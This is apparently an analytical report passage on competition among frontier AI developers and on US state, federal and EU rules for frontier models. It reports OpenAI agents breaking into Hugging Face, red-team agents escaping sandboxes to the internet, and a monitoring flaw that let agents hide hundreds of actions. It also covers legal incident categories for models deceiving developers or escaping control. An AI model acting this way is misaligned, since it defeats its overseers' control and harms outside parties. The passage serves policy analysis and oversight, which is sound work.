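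Developers can also raise standards by copying each other. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first one within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top", but it happened while the promises were easy to keep. Anthropic put its third level of safeguards in place at what it calls reasonable cost, and dropped the pledge before reaching the levels that would have been expensive.

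### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In 2025, OpenAI made its safety commitments conditional on what competitors do. That year's version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's reasoning is that its safeguards achieve less once the same capability is available elsewhere with fewer safeguards.

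To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

If every developer followed OpenAI's clause, it would prevent the worst kind of race, in which companies undercut each other in turn. None could lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, though all could settle just above it. That developer would then have a large influence on safety across the industry, even if it had few customers. The clause permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards but doesn't show that it has. Because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, outsiders should at least be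 able to see when it uses the clause.

### Testing, safety documents and grades

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months for earlier models. People familiar with the tests blamed the pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Either account could be true of a particular model, because a week of automated tests can cover more than a month of manual work but can also miss problems that a patient expert would find.

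Developers have sometimes published safety documents after releasing the model. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a document on the model's tests and limits, until some weeks later. Publishing such documents at release was then a custom, and California's law has since made it a legal duty for large developers.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which compares AI developers. Independent experts grade each company in areas such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers.

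That ranking has more than one possible explanation. Leading companies have more room for precautions, and companies that are behind may take more risks to catch up, as weak teams do in the Armstrong model. But the graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company with good safeguards would score badly. The index compares levels of safety practice, and a low grade does not show whether competition, inexperience or indifference caused it.

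### Spending and staff

Developers have published few figures on safety spending, though a budget would be harder to embellish than a published policy. OpenAI gave one such figure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had introduced a system that checks its models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that the checks used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power used to run the models rather than train them.

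The 20% refers only to the activity that OpenAI monitors, so the share of the company's whole computing budget could be much lower. It also leaves out salaries, research and testing, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The estimate therefore cannot be used to test Gan's assumption that developers devote 5% of their computing to safety.

Evidence about staffing is just as hard to interpret. In late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks from its strongest models. The Financial Times first reported the news, and *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) relayed it in Russian. OpenAI moved the work on biological and cyber risks to other teams and still described the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. Spreading the work could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models,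 or it could leave nobody with the standing to object to a release. The reorganisation is not evidence of a cut without staff numbers from before and after, and the account of it does not mention competition.

Outside evaluators have more money than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The amount reflects donors' concern about AI and is weak evidence of how much developers spend.

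### The pauses of 2026

Several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped work that it could have continued. It did so after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and that its next model, Astra, appeared to be unusually good at hacking. The table lists the work it stopped, including reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

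| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | It restored work job by job; a significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
| July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | It resumed after two weeks |
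| August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | To gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended | It restarted on 28 August |
| September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

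These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race theory, in which competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took. Astra also suggests that a voluntary framework can affect a company's decisions when following it requires a real sacrifice. Anthropic paused some of its own training that summer too.

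These pauses are weaker evidence that competition does not reduce safety. Each lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI acted after its models had caused trouble, when continuing would have been embarrassing and might have led to costly lawsuits. Like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company could pause to protect its own profits and still underinvest in protecting everyone else.

The pauses also exposed earlier gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Before July, the company had concentrated on what it considered its riskiest work and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It may have been in a hurry, or it may have misjudged which work was dangerous. The second explanation fits its later admission that its safety assumptions had been too weak, and even a developer without competitors could make that mistake.

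It is uncertain whether the repairs were sufficient. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from their sandboxes to the live internet. It added that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

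On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found flaws, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI published a fuller set of safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including training without an internet connection, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

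### The calls to slow down

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for more than occasional pauses by single companies. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised evaluators. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed that the industry as a whole needed to slow down.

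Zuckerberg's dissent matters more than a single dissent usually would because Meta is large enough to compete at the frontier. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down without Meta, they would face the same problem as a company bound by a law that doesn't apply to its rival.

By the best outside measure, Anthropic itself has not slowed down. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's essay appeared during METR's review. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company a strong reason to show growth.

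A company can call for a common limit and keep racing until it arrives without contradicting itself, as the two-company example showed. But a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up would behave the same way. Observers could tell a sincere company from an insincere one only by how it responded to a real offer of mutual restraint.

The speed also matters for Anthropic's own policy. Version 3.0 of the policy defines a model as highly capable, for the promises about rivals, if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. METR's comparison uses a different starting point, so it does not show whether Anthropic has reached that threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stood under its policy.

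Readers cannot fully check METR's finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though it let them share their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers, and McCandlish argued that publishing such information would give them a roadmap. His concern is reasonable, but it means that competitive pressure now limits what the public can learn about the race between developers.

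### What became of the promised evaluators

Anthropic carried out most of its promise quickly. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work with access close to an employee's. The team's six researchers received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the November review, which let it remove anything that was not already public.

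OpenAI moved later and promised less than Altman had. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four outside assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. It described the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, under an agreement set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
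- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans a second study, of the monitoring system.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had spoken in September of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet,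 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right based on the published terms. But four groups now have access to material that outsiders could not see a year ago, and the programme could expand after this first phase.

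Using evaluators is the only measure in Amodei's essay that both companies have begun to carry out, and it is also the only one that leaves each company free to choose its own speed. The evaluators' reports could still make mutual restraint easier by showing each company what its rivals are doing.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September covers more companies. Altman, Amodei and Musk signed it, as did Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train their models. They promised internal safety controls, a board committee to oversee them, and assessment by outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also left open the possibility of future regulation, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

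The accord lacks nearly everything that would make it an enforceable duty. Its central obligation is so loose that Anthropic and OpenAI both present their evaluator programmes as fulfilling it, although one gives far more access than the other. The accord gives no regulator the power to inspect companies for breaches. Because it is voluntary, a signatory that ignores it faces no fine or order, only bad publicity and perhaps informal government pressure.

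The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted a post in which OpenAI wrote that its assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord there but not Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and he took this as a sign of retreat. An agreement that six companies can all sign will tend to require only what the most reluctant of them accepts. If companies then treat it as the standard for good conduct, it can lead the more ambitious ones to weaken their commitments as well as lead others to strengthen theirs.

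### Whether the race caused weaker safeguards

There is good evidence that the leading developers compete hard and watch one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included provisions about rivals in their safety policies, and Anthropic withholds research findings because competitors might use them. There is much less evidence that competition has made safeguards weaker than they would otherwise be. The best evidence is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge, because a company rarely gains by admitting that competition led it to weaken a safeguard. However, blaming rivals is also more comfortable than admitting that a promise was unwise. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times described a change in actual practice, but they were anonymous and their accounts covered only one company.

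In a lawsuit filed in November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and he counts the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents of lost control. OpenAI can contest these allegations. Even if Bonta proves them, that would not show that competition was the cause, because a company can put growth first out of ambition alone.

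The most useful data for separating these explanations would be dated records of each release, showing how much testing time safety staff first planned, how much they got, and which tests they dropped. Because developers do not choose when their rivals launch, competition would be the likely cause if testing periods repeatedly shrank just after a rival's launch and stayed as planned at other times. Researchers would also need to count the serious flaws that users found after release, since a shorter test is a weaker safeguard only if it misses more of them. With so few companies, researchers would need several years of releases to rule out chance.

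Spending and staff figures would help if every company reported them the same way each year, as shares of its total computing and workforce. A safety team can double in size and still become a smaller share of the company if the rest of the company triples. Internal messages about release dates could show why a company made a decision, and the California case may make some of them public.

OpenAI's pauses offer a smaller test that would need no new law. Comparing its customer numbers and revenue from August to October with those of Anthropic and Google would show whether a leading developer loses business to its rivals when it stops training for two weeks. Any losses could take months to appear, because customers notice a late model more than an interrupted training run. If OpenAI still lost little after that time, short delays for safety may cost developers less than they fear.

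## Which developers are covered, and what they must publish and report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply only to frontier developers, and the federal FRONTIER Act would do the same. All four use a threshold of 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this was also the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

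The three states reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined large developers by computing power but later switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

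The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's definitions almost word for word. The California text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows many of the same definitions but measures money differently. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test.

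| Law | Status on 4 December 2026 | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the heavier duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
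| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July 2026; not law | Same as California | Over 36 months: more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; top tier, more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Same as California |
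| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; duties began in August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption | None | No figure; large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |

The harm threshold limits the dangers that companies' safety documents must address, but does not affect which companies a law covers. A theft of $900 million by an AI agent would fall below the threshold. So would a fault that killed one person in each of 60 separate accidents, because the American texts count only the harm from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The harm must also result from the model helping somebody make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

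### The federal tiers and two invented companies

The FRONTIER Act would count a developer's AI spending as well as its revenue. Any frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer that passed the $50 million and $1 billion thresholds would be "large", and would have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly compliance audit. One that passed the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds would be "very large", and would have to hire an independent verification organization. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

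Alder, an invented start-up, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue was $300 million last year and $550 million over three years, during which it spent $4 billion on AI. Under the state laws, Alder is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue last year was below $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as a large developer but not a very large one.

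Birch, also invented, is an online retailer with revenue of $40 billion a year. It has spent $12 billion on AI over three years, but its best model took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. None of the American texts covers Birch, though the EU rules would if it sold the model in Europe. If Birch then used another 5 × 10^25 operations to improve the same model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, because the American definitions add later training to the original run. Birch would become a large frontier developer in all three states and a very large one under the FRONTIER Act, and its retail revenue would count towards the revenue test.

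Counting spending makes sense, because AI developers can spend billions before they earn much. But a developer has to meet both tests to reach a higher federal tier. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and had nothing to sell would stay in the lowest tier under every American text, however capable its model. It might also be hard to monitor, because a company has to publish a model report only once it makes the model available to others.

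The state laws also have weak enforcement for the lowest tier. Alder would have to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty provisions in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the government seek penalties from any frontier developer that broke the Act's reporting rules.

Businesses that buy AI services are mostly outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's RAISE Act. A hospital that connects a frontier model to its patient records would therefore have no obligations under the act, though medical and privacy laws would still apply.

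### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Lawmakers use computing power as a criterion for which developers to cover because developers can estimate it in advance and because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. However, it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Yet the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 was good enough to alarm investors in American technology companies a month later.

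More efficient training could widen this gap. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A developer could then reproduce whatever made today's model dangerous and stay far below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with much less computing power.

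The threshold can also miss a system that is dangerous because of the tools it can use. A weaker model with access to a company's servers may be able to do more damage than a stronger one that only answers questions, but the access adds nothing to its training compute. Running a thousand copies at once, or letting one copy work on a problem for a week, adds nothing either. The threshold can also be too broad, covering a very large model that people use only for translation.

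California's lawmakers knew that SB 53's threshold might become outdated. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to enact any change.

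The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them could spare companies whose models had become ordinary as computing got cheaper. But if a model trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The EU's rules are more flexible. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold, and it can designate an individual model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

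### SB 1047 and the objection to size

California's main argument about size-based rules was in 2024, over SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, later, to have yearly outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

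OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The bill passed both houses. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model. It would have applied strict rules to a large model doing something trivial but none to a small model making decisions in a hospital.

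Newsom was right that a size threshold can miss dangerous models, but that objection does not explain very well why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, and its revenue test exempts many smaller companies from the main duties, so it has the same fault. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

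After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill drew on the group's advice and passed the Senate 37–0, but it lost some of its stricter provisions before becoming law. An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a draft that required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. It also omits a "kill switch" requirement from earlier proposals, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes.

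As first drafted, New York's bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended law contains no such prohibition. Both states replaced their proposed limits on what a company could release with disclosure rules.

There is still a reasonable case for size-based rules. They leave small companies alone, and the first model with a new dangerous ability is likely to come from a developer with a lot of computing power. Rules based on how people use a model would cover small systems in sensitive settings, as Newsom wanted, but they would come too late for some risks, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights before anyone has used it. A state could adopt both kinds of rule, since they address different dangers.

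### What a safety framework must contain

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies when a model might pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover recognised standards, outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and updates to the framework itself. Finally, it must address the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

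The law prescribes which subjects a developer's framework must cover, but not what the developer must commit to on each. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in its 2025 analysis that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose. For example, one large developer might promise eight weeks of biological testing by outside experts before each release, while another promises only that its own staff will assess biological risks for as long as they consider appropriate. Both frameworks would cover the subject, but if each company then tested for six weeks, only the first would break the law.

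This kind of rule can therefore penalize a company for promising more. A lawyer for the first company would have good reason to suggest vaguer wording next year. The penalty in the two-company example restored safety because it applied to any company that cut its safeguards. SB 53 penalizes a company only for cutting safeguards it promised, so a company can avoid the penalty by promising less. Publication may limit this effect, since customers, journalists and employees can compare frameworks. That pressure is probably strongest on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

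Developers can change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 would not stop a developer from removing a promise to pause from the framework the law requires, as Anthropic removed one from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The wording even seems to allow a company to weaken its framework and release a model under the weaker version before publishing the change.

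New York requires slightly more than California, because a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. The bigger difference is that New York has created a permanent office to administer the law, inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. California has no equivalent regulator for frameworks. No official there approves a framework before it takes effect, and the attorney general can act only by suing. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit.

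The FRONTIER Act could turn the list of subjects into a set of standards. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. Those requirements could specify which tests a developer must run and what results would rule out a release, or they could repeat the headings in the bill, which require little more than the state laws do. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that came later.

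### Model reports, redactions and false statements

A transparency report covers a single frontier model, unlike a framework, which covers all of a developer's frontier models. Under the state laws, a frontier developer must publish this report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold could complete the report without having tested the model for danger, because it need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions.

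Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under the framework. They can include these in the model card or system card that many of them already publish. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also call for summaries in a machine-readable format. The federal bill would let a developer postpone publication if it released a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary received the report by then.

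The state laws let developers redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some secrecy makes sense, because a report that explained exactly how a model helped its testers design a toxin would be dangerous to publish. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

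The FRONTIER Act would also allow redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". That phrase could cover much of a safety framework, which describes how a developer prevents risks. In return, the developer would have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary. The state laws contain no such general duty, so a state official who suspected that a company had redacted something embarrassing would usually have to investigate or sue to find out.

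SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition covers statements made anywhere, including in interviews, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The federal version would apply only to statements in transparency reports, and only if the developer knew they were inaccurate or misleading. A company could therefore mislead the public about its safeguards in a press release without breaching this part of the bill, although general laws against deception might still apply.

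### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer has these duties even if its own safety framework promises little. But the Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how small the remaining risk must be.

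The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must consider four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept and explain why. If a model's risk is above that level, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. Before releasing any such model, the developer must also send a report justifying the decision to the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

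Like SB 53, the code leaves developers considerable freedom, because those who sign it choose their own acceptance criteria. The main difference is that under the code an official reads the justification and can challenge it. The AI Office receives the full framework and model report, while the developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, the public can read the frameworks and model reports, but officials have no automatic right to a fuller version.

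A regulator with expert staff and full access could ask better questions than a journalist with a redacted document. But if the documents stay confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have asked those questions.

### An incident, from discovery to regulator

In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer does not have to report the theft of its best model's weights as a critical safety incident unless the theft results in death or bodily injury.

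Loss of control likewise counts only if it injures someone. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $10 million worth of data but injured nobody, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. The state laws also cover two other kinds of incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident is clearly an early warning, and the developer has to judge whether the deception was serious enough to report.

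The FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition for both theft and loss of control, which is a substantial improvement. Stolen weights may not be used to plan an attack until months after the theft, and officials can do more with a report if they receive it before the harm occurs. Removing the condition would bring in more reports of minor events, but the number should be manageable because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

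| Rules | Do theft of weights and loss of control count without injury? | Usual deadline | Deadline if life is in danger | Who receives the usual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | 24 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
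| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours | 24 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| EU Code of Practice | Theft does; loss of control only if it causes a listed harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

The deadlines also have different starting points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois and under the federal bill, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York's rule is much the same. In the example, the FRONTIER Act would therefore require a report by Thursday evening. The company could not wait until it had finished investigating, but it could amend the report later. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and two days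 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority that can respond, such as the police. The state form for ordinary reports is short and must have room for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, but officials are required to review only developers' reports.

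Once officials receive a report, the laws leave most of what follows to their judgment. California's Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The incident provisions do not require officials to visit the company, warn other developers or tell the public, and do not give them power to order a repair. If two developers had the same security weakness, the second would learn of it only if an official or the first developer chose to share the information.

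A developer with customers across the country might have to send the same report to three states. The laws let a state accept compliance with federal incident rules instead, if those rules are at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept the federal rules only if they also required comparable outside audits.

### Models that stay inside the company

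Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it, and they may never release some models. The public and the company's customers would know little about such a model, so the state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to that schedule, as the Under Secretary would under the federal bill. In California the company only has to tell the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets out this duty.

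The summaries could give officials some warning of a dangerous model before its release, but their value depends on the assessments behind them. SB 53 calls for a summary of "any assessment" and does not specify how often a company must assess its models or what it must test. The requirement that a company describe internal risks in its framework helps a little, because a company that promises monthly assessments there would have to carry them out.

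These reports are confidential, so they cannot encourage the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts when firms see each other's progress. One reason for the secrecy is that publishing the details could help rivals catch up. Officials could perhaps publish how many developers were using a more capable model internally than the one they sold, without naming the companies, but no current law requires that.

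### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company about a violation of the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The same protection covers reports that they have reasonable cause to believe show that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

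Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter, leaving out any whom the employee has accused. If a retaliation case reaches court, the employee has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This helps employees because the company holds most of the records about why it dismissed somebody.

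The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for safety. A salesperson or software engineer without that responsibility who sees something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also does not mention journalists. But it does let covered employees report catastrophic dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

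The Illinois General Assembly adopted much of California's approach, including the anonymous reporting channel, and added the state's emergency agency to the authorities that employees can contact. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

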